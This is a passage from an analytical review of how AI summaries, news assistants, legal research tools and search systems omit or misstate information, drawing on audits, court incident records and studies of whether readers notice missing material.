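Suppose the contract requires the company to give ninety days' notice, and one summary includes this number while another mentions only that the company must give notice. The tester changes "ninety" in the contract to "forty-five" and leaves both summaries as they are. A language model then calculates how probable each summary is, given the original contract and given the altered one. The word "ninety" should be much less probable given the altered contract, so the first summary's probability should drop. The second summary fits both versions equally well, so its probability should hardly change.

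The score is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Write ℓ(S | X) for the score of summary S given source X, and X′ for the altered source. The effect of the change is:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large Δ suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests that it does not. If the probability of "ninety" falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in a 20-token summary, and nothing else changes, Δ is (ln 0.8 − ln 0.05)/20, or about 0.14. In a 200-token summary, the same fall gives only 0.014, so a single fact should be harder to detect in a longer summary.

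Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a given fact and one without it. When they picked one summary of each kind at random and averaged the effect of up to three different replacements, the method told the two apart 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and the best method that only compared texts reached 64%. With replacements from a different example, the result fell to between 53% and 55%, which shows that the method responds to the particular fact and not to any change in the source.

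However, the signal also depends on wording. Replacing "simple" with its synonym "straightforward" in one source reversed the order of the two summaries. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such rewordings, the success rate was 59% to 62%, compared with 71% to 78% for a single replacement before the correction. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from words that the summary shares with its source, so a summary that states a fact in different words may appear to omit it.

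Many of the "omissions" in the test were losses of detail, such as "several years" for "six years" or "a large share" for "nearly three quarters". Twelve of the 80 pairs also had construction faults, though excluding them changed the results little. The method needs access to a model's token probabilities, and somebody has to choose the fact to test. The employee could use it to check whether a summary mentions the renewal clause, but would already have to know that the clause was worth checking.

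### Why the item was missing

Some omissions occur even when the model has all the knowledge it needs. Finding a line deleted from a poem requires no knowledge of poetry, and a model that can say whether "balloon" contains a double letter has no knowledge gap when it leaves "balloon" off a list of such words. These failures are closer to inattention. Reasoning helped on the word lists, which supports this view, because reasoning gives the model more steps but no new facts.

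The share of WordNet's synonyms that the Qwen models listed rose from 23% for the smallest model to 58% for the largest, which suggests that the small models did not know some of the words or their meanings. But the larger models were much better at recognising synonyms than at listing them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain all the omissions.

A length limit forces a model to omit some facts, and which ones it omits depends on what it treats as important. To separate the effects of the limit from those of the model's judgement, an experimenter could raise the limit and see whether the missing fact appears. If it does not, the experimenter could ask the model, with the source still in the prompt, whether the fact belongs in the summary. If the answer is yes, the model could judge the fact's importance but failed to apply that judgement when writing the summary; if it is no, the model's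 criteria for importance differ from the experimenter's.

That difference can be a gap in the model's knowledge of the field. Choosing important sentences with GPT-5-mini led to far fewer confirmed omissions than choosing them with a model trained on clinicians' own summaries, so what a general model selects for a hospital summary seems to differ from what a clinician would include. The model can also lack knowledge about the reader. If the employee asks for a summary without mentioning that she wants to end the contract, the assistant can't know that she needs the renewal clause.

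## Audits of products and records of incidents

An auditor questions a finished product and sees only what a customer would see. A wrong answer may come from the model, from the search or from a website that blocks the search, and the auditor often cannot tell which. Audits therefore reveal less about causes than experiments do, but they measure the systems people use.

### Journalists grade four assistants

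The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited AI assistants' answers about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sources, context, added opinion, and how well they separated opinion from fact.

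They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and some problem in 81%. The table gives the shares with significant problems.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sources | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | about 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% |

The 45% includes true answers with a missing or unsuitable link, so it is not the share of false answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers overall, and between 18% and 22% for each assistant. Problems with Gemini's sources account for much of the rest. Without Gemini, the 45% would fall to about 34%.

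The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The EBU and BBC suspect that the request prompted some of these attributions.

The answers included all three kinds of failure. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot did not explain the calculation but mentioned that Brexit had spared the United Kingdom from the tariffs on the European Union. When asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that it was Francis, who had died the month before. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Like "sixty days",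 this claim came from a real but outdated document.

Some omissions made true statements misleading. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, scientists had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Anyone who opened the link could have found this error. A journalist at Rai, the Italian broadcaster, spotted an omission that was harder to notice. Copilot's answer about raising the sunken yacht *Bayesian* didn't mention that a diver's death had delayed the work.

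The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. That total includes some questions that individual broadcasters had added. Journalists also complained that the answers sounded equally sure whether or not they were right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* measured a similar problem in a model that runs on users' own devices. The model's confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy.

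Checking a single answer could take a journalist several hours, which few readers would spend. But the journalists were not neutral, because they worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants used and sometimes misrepresented, and they knew they were grading AI. They had no human-written answers for comparison, so the audit does not show how often a journalist's short answer would have failed the same test. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and some of that variation may reflect differences in how strictly the journalists graded.

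### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four assistants in December 2024. Significant problems appeared in 51% of the BBC's 362 answers in that round and 37% of its 237 in the second, a drop that chance would not easily explain. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second.

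Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish company that studies newspaper readership, repeated the audit and presented the results in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports significant problems in 46% of answers from three assistants, each of which was asked 60 questions. Sourcing problems affected 27% of answers and accuracy problems 19%, both close to the international figures. The article also breaks the results down by four types of publication, but no mix of the four reproduces the overall rates for all three assistants, so the breakdown is best ignored.

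The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, at an event alongside a United Nations meeting in Geneva (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures describe products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which several newer generations have since replaced.

### Same-day news in six languages

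Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a later study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, and started with the documents. They collected articles from six regional BBC services each day from 9 to 22 February 2026 and used Gemini 3 Flash to turn them into 2,100 multiple-choice questions in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Six models with web search answered each question at about the same time. A typical question was which city would host the second round of peace talks between Russia and Ukraine.

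This design makes retrieval misses easier to count. Every question came from a published article, so the researchers knew that at least one document contained the answer.

The four best models chose the right option more than 90% of the time. The table shows the results of this test and of a separate one that used questions containing a false detail.

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, questions with a false detail | False detail flagged |
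|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Real users don't have five options to choose from, and the models were less accurate without them. When Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions in both formats on a single day in April, accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without, so the error rate more than doubled. With web search switched off, the models answered 51% to 61% of the multiple-choice questions from the United States and Canada service correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This may be because same-day news often concerns people and disputes already covered in a model's training data.

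Every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English sources, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet. In one case, the models gave the figure from English maritime sources for Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors, 10% to 12%, instead of the 7% reported in a BBC Hindi article.

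Suzgun and colleagues attribute part of the gap to BBC Hindi's coverage of subjects such as local news and transport, on which the models did worse in every language. They also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely, so a reader in Delhi might get better answers.

### Why the news answers were wrong

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. They attributed 38.8% to searches that returned nothing useful and 32.7% to searches that returned a different source on the same topic with different details. These two causes make up 71.5% of the errors, which is why the paper calls retrieval the main bottleneck. Only 3.3% came from misreading a correct source. In another 8.2%, the model that made the error relied on its own reasoning or earlier beliefs instead of what it had found.

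The labels are less certain than these precise percentages make them seem. All three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors. For another 9.4%, each judge chose a different cause, and the label was assigned by a fixed order of priority. The judges had to infer what had gone wrong because the companies do not publish how their searches work.

"Retrieval" also covers several problems with different remedies. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, and three of the six models cited it in at most 0.2% of answers. A model that cannot read the original article has to find the same fact elsewhere, even if its search works well. The model also does part of the work of choosing search terms and deciding which result to trust, as Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge.

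Some answers marked wrong may not be false. If two respectable sources give different figures for merchant sailors, the answer key accepts only the one in the BBC article. The researchers call answers that give the other figure "smart wrong", because they agree with the evidence the model consulted. As with "sixty days", a reader who followed the link would not find the problem.

### Questions with one false detail

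The separate test measured how models respond when the user is mistaken. On four days, Gemini 3 Flash altered one detail in questions from the United States and Canada service, and four models answered 100 altered questions each. Each question had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

One article described the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe as six friends and three guides. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one option was "six friends and three guides". All five specific answers added up to nine people, so a model could have noticed the problem without searching.

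GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% on ordinary questions to 19% on questions from the same days that contained a false detail, about what guessing among six options would give. Grok 4's fell from 96% to 70%. Suzgun and colleagues also checked whether each model flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning. Grok 4 chose the right option most often but did this less often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro.

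The paper attributes Grok's result to good retrieval, which recovers the right facts even when the model does not detect the trap. That explanation fits poorly with the scoring, because the paper also equates a correct answer with abstaining, and a model can choose "insufficient information" without recovering any fact.

The scoring may also penalise a helpful answer. Another altered question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed, and wrongly attributed the figure to the Heritage Foundation. The article attributed the figure, 53%, to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that named the right organisation and then chose 53% would have corrected the user's mistake but been marked wrong. This may partly explain why Claude flagged 78% of the false details but chose the right option only 46% of the time.

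The paper's abstract reports that the most vulnerable model accepted fabricated facts 64% of the time. That model is GPT-5, and the figure counts every question on which it did not flag the false detail, even if its answer was right. Counted the same way, Grok 4 accepted 41%, but at least 11 of those 41 answers were right. The difference between not flagging a false detail and answering wrongly matters less for GPT-5, since at least 45 of its 64 answers that did not flag the detail were wrong. The test used 100 deliberately misleading questions in one language, so it does not show how often ordinary users would get such answers.

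### Legal research tools

Legal publishers sell tools that search case law before a model writes an answer. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, tested three of them with more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites that range as evidence that searching does not prevent invented law.

The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. It classed refusals, and answers without a supporting citation for their main claims, separately as "incomplete". Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a hallucination rate of about 17%, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete answers, roughly one in five answers from Lexis+ AI was a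 hallucination, compared with more than two in five from Ask Practical Law AI.

A lawyer can usually see that an answer is incomplete in this sense, because the tool has refused or has cited nothing. The category does not measure omissions, so a memo that leaves out the leading case could still count as accurate if everything in it was true, relevant and supported. The publishers have also changed their products since 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

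### Searches checked against finished reviews

Systematic reviews in medicine provide a better way to count what a search misses. Researchers try to find every study on a question, usually by searching several databases and screening thousands of abstracts. Their final list of included studies can then serve as an answer key for an AI search tool.

In 2025, Lau and Golder compared Elicit, a tool that finds and summarises research papers, with the original searches for four completed reviews. Elicit found about 40% of the included studies on average, ranging from about a quarter to just over two-thirds depending on the review. The original searches found about 95%. Elicit's precision was much higher, at about 42% compared with less than 8% for the original searches.

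Users can judge a search's precision from its results, but not its recall. For a review with 50 relevant studies, these averages would mean about 48 results, 20 of them relevant. The search would look good because nearly half the results are useful, and nothing on the screen would suggest that it missed the other 30 relevant studies.

The comparison favours the original searches, because it scores both methods against a list made up largely of studies that those searches had found. A study that both Elicit and the original searches missed doesn't lower either score. Elicit found some included studies that the original searches had missed, so Lau and Golder saw it as a useful addition to a traditional search. The comparison also covered only four reviews, and Elicit may have improved since.

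### Invented law in court

Audits measure how often a product fails in tests. Incident records show failures in real use, but only those that somebody noticed and wrote down.

The best-known record is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court cases in which generative AI produced false material, usually citations of judgments that do not exist. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill, a software vendor, reported from the database's page that the list had 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

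LawDistrict found that people without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the American cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). The headline of Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) is wrong, because the database then held about 1,800 cases in total, including those involving people without a lawyer.

More people now use models to draft filings, and judges and opponents now know to check, so the growth does not show that models invent more law than they used to. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, and asks why nobody has since found more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the list can include an old case only if a court noticed the false material and put it on record, so it would miss a case from 2023 in which the judge ignored a citation she could not find.

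The list also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that, on this data, specialised legal tools seem more reliable than general chatbots. That may be true, but if many more people used ChatGPT, it would lead the list even with the same error rate as the specialised tools.

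False material can survive a review. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

A federal judge in Mississippi also issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented passages of a statute, after a law clerk used an AI tool. In October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

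A report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025 also cited publications that did not exist. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references and a misquoted court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. Rudge could recognise the false references because he knew the field, and anyone else could then confirm this by looking them up.

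### Why missed documents leave few records

Readers can expose a false citation by looking it up. An opposing lawyer can search for the case name, find nothing and tell the judge. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) points out that the database of these incidents includes only people who were caught. The table arranges the kinds of error by how someone could catch them and gives the approximate counts that Blaze News took from the database in July 2026.

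| Error | How someone could catch it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Invented judgment | Look up the citation | 1,500 |
| Real judgment, misrepresented | Read the judgment | 750 |
| False quotation | Search the judgment for the words | 500 |
| Outdated advice | Know or find out that the law has changed | more than 30 |
| Repealed law | Check whether the law is still in force | more than 15 |
| Missed precedent | Repeat the research | outside the database's scope |

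It would be a mistake to conclude that models invent cases far more often than they miss them. The number of recorded errors depends on how common each error is and on how likely someone is to catch it and blame AI:

recorded A / recorded B = (actual A / actual B) × (chance of recording A / chance of recording B)

Suppose filings contain 1,000 invented judgments, of which courts record half, and 1,000 missed precedents, of which they record 1%. The record would show 500 invented judgments and 10 missed precedents, a ratio of 50 to 1, even though the two errors are equally common.

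Courts can catch missed precedents because the opposing side has an incentive to cite cases that help it, though both sides may miss the same case if they use similar tools. Even when the other side cites the missing case, the judge will usually treat the omission as ordinary argument, since lawyers overlooked cases long before they used AI and the filing contains no evidence that a search tool was responsible. An invented judgment, by contrast, immediately raises the suspicion of AI.

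Ease of detection does not fully explain why repealed laws make up a tiny share of the list, since checking whether a statute is still in force is not much harder than looking up a judgment. Citations of repealed laws may actually be rarer in filings, or judges may see them as human carelessness and not mention AI.

The roughly 45 cases of outdated advice and repealed law are the closest this record comes to harm from a missed document. Even in these, the lawyer's tool may have retrieved the newer law but not used it, or may never have searched. The court record therefore documents fines, wasted hearings and a cancelled injunction from invented material, but hardly any harm traceable to a document that a search failed to return. The database does not collect such cases, so their scarcity is little evidence of how often the harm occurs. Readers of cited answers are also unlikely to supply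 the missing evidence. In a survey reported in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026), only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources.

### Do 83% of failures escape the metrics?

Companies that run RAG systems often monitor them with automated scores. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims that current metrics miss 83% of these systems' failures in real use.

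The figure is based on a classification of failures drawn from more than 150 papers. For each type, Guo gives its frequency in production and the rate at which three automated methods (RAGAS, ARES and RGB) detect it. At least one frequency, the 15% for failures that span several levels of the classification, is an estimate. The detection rates come from tests with fixed cut-offs, and the test of RAGAS used 400 planted or known violations.

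The overall share of failures that metrics miss can depend heavily on the assumed mix of failure types. Suppose that metrics detect 50% of one type and 5% of another. If the two types are equally common, the metrics miss 72.5% of all failures. If the second type is four times as common as the first, the same metrics miss 86%.

Other studies show how much the mix of failures depends on the test. Retrieval accounted for most of the errors in the news audit. In their test of three products, Rosario and colleagues found that the most frequent source of failure was answering from memory when information was missing. This is true only of the rate of failure, because Gemini gave more wrong answers in total to the ordinary questions, which were far more numerous.

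The result also depends on the cut-offs. In these tests, RAGAS flagged an answer when its score fell below 0.7. A higher cut-off would catch more failures but also reject more good answers, so the share that "escapes" depends partly on the chosen cut-off. For these reasons, the 83% is better read as the result of one classification and one set of thresholds than as a measurement of products in general.

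Guo has firmer evidence for a narrower point, that a single score cannot show which part of a system has failed. In a test with 500 questions, the RAGAS faithfulness score, which is meant to measure whether an answer agrees with the retrieved text, changed about as much when the retrieval changed as when the answer did. An engineer could not tell from a low score whether to fix the search or the model.

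## Studies of whether readers notice

When automated scores miss a failure, only a reader can still catch it. The classic test of whether readers do so predates language models. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) compared how many relevant documents two lawyers obtained from the files of their own case with how many the lawyers thought they had obtained.

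### Satisfied with a fifth of the documents

The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a corporate lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, later identified the lawsuit as a $237 million dispute over the building of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. The software was IBM's STAIRS, which returned documents containing the words or combinations of words that a user typed.

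The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into queries and sent the lawyers copies of the documents they found. The lawyers graded each one as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. Both lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case, so signing off meant they thought they had that many.

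To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. Instead, they drew random samples from parts of it that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside the search results. The estimate leaves out any relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so true recall may have been even lower.

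Blair and Maron scored 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the documents returned were relevant, but the searches found only 20% of the relevant documents. Only one search met the lawyers' standard, finding 78.7% of the relevant documents, and the worst found 2.8%.

The lawyers had set 75% as a minimum and did not estimate recall after each search. The study therefore shows that they were badly overconfident, but not exactly by how much.

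The lawyers may have mistaken good precision for good recall. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers were quicker to accept results that were nearly all relevant. Precision was 85.4% for the searches they accepted at once and 79% overall, a difference that could be due to chance. On five requests, average recall was 10.7% when the paralegals typed the queries and 15.2% when the lawyers did, which could also be due to chance.

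The searches missed documents mainly because the documents used different words from the search terms. People involved in an accident called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and some documents discussed only the technical fault. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. The researchers also spent over 40 hours tracing the various names of one device through the files, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

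Users also lowered recall when they shortened a long list of results by requiring more words, and they could see only that the list had become short enough to read. If a searcher thinks of a useful word with a probability of 0.7, and a relevant document contains it with a probability of 0.7, a query that requires five such words will find a given relevant document with a probability of (0.7 × 0.7)^5, or about 3%. This calculation by Blair and Maron assumes that the words occur independently, which probably exaggerates the loss, since documents on one subject share much of their vocabulary.

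The lawyers knew the case well but did not notice how much was missing. Blair and Maron explain this by the difference between recognising and remembering. The lawyers could recognise a relevant document when they saw one, and when the researchers gave them the same documents again without telling them, their judgements were almost perfectly consistent. But they could not list from memory the relevant documents they had not seen. Models had the same difficulty when reviewing lists of synonyms.

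Blair reports that IBM had claimed a recall of 80% to 90% for STAIRS, and that Salton, a prominent researcher in the field, thought the measured performance was typical of working systems and even rather good. If Salton was right, STAIRS was not unusually bad, but the lawyers' belief was still wrong. Vector search handles synonyms much better, so the 20% figure can't be used to estimate how current products perform, but their users still see only what the search found.

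Their opponents seem not to have noticed either. According to Blair, they settled partly because the defence had convinced them that it had better control of its documents.

### What searchers think they are missing

Mansourian and Ford (2007), in *Search persistence and failure on the web*, interviewed 37 academics, researchers and research students about their web searches. The interviewees generally knew that they might be missing some results, and some worried about this more than others.

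The fullest account is Mansourian's doctoral thesis, *Information visibility on the Web and conceptions of success and failure* (2006), which is based on interviews in three biology-related departments at the University of Sheffield. One interviewee trusted Google so completely that they assumed anything it didn't find was "not out there". After the interviewer explained that search engines do not reach the whole web, the same person began to think that they probably did miss things. Another could never tell whether a search had failed because the information did not exist or because the query was poor, and so did not know when to stop. The thesis also quotes someone who repeated searches a month apart, got different material each time, and rightly concluded that each search had shown only part of what was available.

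Ford and Mansourian (2006), in *The invisible web*, use the term "cognitive invisibility" for the searcher's view of what is out of reach, as distinct from what a search engine technically cannot reach. For example, a searcher may conclude that information does not exist when the only problem was a poor query.

Mansourian and Ford found that people decided when to stop searching based on how much they thought they were missing and how important it was. Some considered the risk inconsequential and searched only cursorily, while others feared a disaster and searched extensively. In the thesis, an academic imagines a doctoral student terrified that an examiner will ask about a paper the student has overlooked. Mansourian and Ford compare this behaviour to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

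Satisficing is sensible when people can judge what is good enough, as they usually can when choosing a restaurant. People searching for documents have to guess how many they have missed and how important those are. The lawyers in the BART case guessed badly, even though the stakes were high and they had set themselves a strict standard. We can't tell from the interviews whether the Sheffield scientists guessed any better, because nobody checked what their searches had missed.

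### Confidence from wording and length

Readers have even less to judge by when they get a single written answer instead of a list of results. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) examines what readers infer from the wording of such an answer. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

Each of 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all long superseded.

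Steyvers and colleagues then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 75% to 78% for the models' own confidence, but only 59% to 60% for the confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

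In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it began with "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, which may not be a real difference.

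On multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer after reading the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, although it was wrong on about half of the questions. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so the result fits the common case of people asking about something they don't know, but it is weak evidence about experts, such as a lawyer reading a legal memo.

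### Links and trust

A link should let readers check an answer without special knowledge, but it can also increase their trust before they check anything. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written Google results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The nine searches included gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw the text without references, others with valid references, and others with broken or invented ones.

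References made participants trust the text more and made them more willing to share it. The increase was the same whether the references were valid or not.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were web pages that matched the answer, and for others they were taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

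Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with matching ones. Both kinds of citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for fewer than one in ten answers. Either those few checks had a large effect, or the groups differed for some other reason. The statistical tests also seem to have treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are.

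If the difference is real, it may be due to the kind of bad link readers saw. A link about football under an answer about the Moon is obviously wrong, while an invented reference can look plausible.

The number of citations is also a poor sign of accuracy. In the test of same-day news, Suzgun and colleagues told six models to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Pro did so least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but it was more accurate than GPT-5, which did so in 97.8%. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a reader who preferred the one with more links would have chosen the less accurate of these two.

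### How often readers open a source

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded whether people in a user study hovered over or clicked on references in several chatbots. Hover and click rates were both below 25% for every chatbot, yet satisfaction remained high, even with systems whose references were less accurate. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of ordinary Google users. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary above the results.

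| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations for which the participant checked a citation with the mouse | 9.8% |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Hovering over references in ChatGPT, the highest of any system | about 22% |
| The same | Clicking on references in ChatGPT | about 12% |
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Visits to a page with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |

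The rates are not comparable, because hovering takes less effort than opening a page and participants in the first two studies knew they were being studied. But all the rates are low, and the lowest comes from everyday use.

The Google users also clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. These clicks matter when the summary misses a document, because another result may contain it. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of query, but Google decides which searches get an Overview, so differences between the searches may still explain part of it.

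A low rate of clicking can be reasonable, since nobody needs to open a source to believe that Paris is in France. It matters more whether people check the answers that are likely to be wrong, and there is only weak evidence on this. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people check, but the participants chose which answers to check, so they may sensibly have checked the ones they already doubted.

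### Professionals as reviewers

Many safety rules rely on a professional to read the model's text before anyone acts on it. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers on how they handle references, which are among the easiest claims to check. Of 94 authors, 41.5% said they copied reference entries without checking them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

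These groups are small and described their own habits. The reviewers who never suspected a fake reference may also have received papers that contained none. Still, 41.3% of the respondents who used AI said they came across invented references often or very often, so reviewers have reason to be suspicious.

An experiment with planted errors would measure detection directly. Researchers could take accurate contract summaries and change the notice period in some, delete the renewal clause from others and leave the rest alone. They would ask lawyers to mark everything wrong or missing in the summaries. Half the lawyers would also get the contract. The unchanged summaries would show how often the lawyers raised false alarms.

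The experiments on trust were not designed to test whether readers notice missing information. Steyvers and colleagues asked about answers that were right or wrong as a whole. Li and Aral asked participants whether a response seemed complete, as one of five questions about trust, but did not remove facts to see whether anyone noticed. Ding and colleagues cut every answer to at most three sentences, which must have removed useful material from some, but did not measure whether participants noticed the loss. The clinicians who reviewed hospital summaries for Lin and colleagues confirmed omissions that software had flagged, which is far easier than finding them unaided.

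The BART case comes closest to a real test of whether readers notice missing material. The lawyers were professionals, the missing documents existed, and the lawyers could have asked for another search at any time. But nobody planted false statements in the same files, so the study cannot show whether the lawyers would have noticed false statements more often than missing documents.

### Warnings

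Steyvers and colleagues examined whether readers judge a model's answers better when the wording matches the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with low model confidence. In these ratings, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy.

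This was a calculation from existing data, and no participant used a system whose wording always matched the quality of its answers. In the experiment, "I am sure" appeared on both good and bad answers, so participants had no reason to learn to rely on it. A system that used the phrase only with good answers might have a larger effect.

The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in the selected data. A reader can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, so a warning is useful mainly to someone who can look the matter up or ask a colleague.

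Li and Aral tested two versions of coloured highlighting. One used orange for text in which the model had low confidence, and the other added green for text in which it had high confidence. Highlighting made participants less willing to trust and share the text. According to the paper's abstract, this happened whether the confidence was high or low. But both versions included orange, which may have lowered trust in each, so the result does not show that green highlighting alone has this effect.

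Highlighting sentences that their cited sources do not support would be more useful for checking than highlighting low confidence, because it shows readers what to compare. Neither Li and Aral nor Steyvers and colleagues tested this kind of highlighting.

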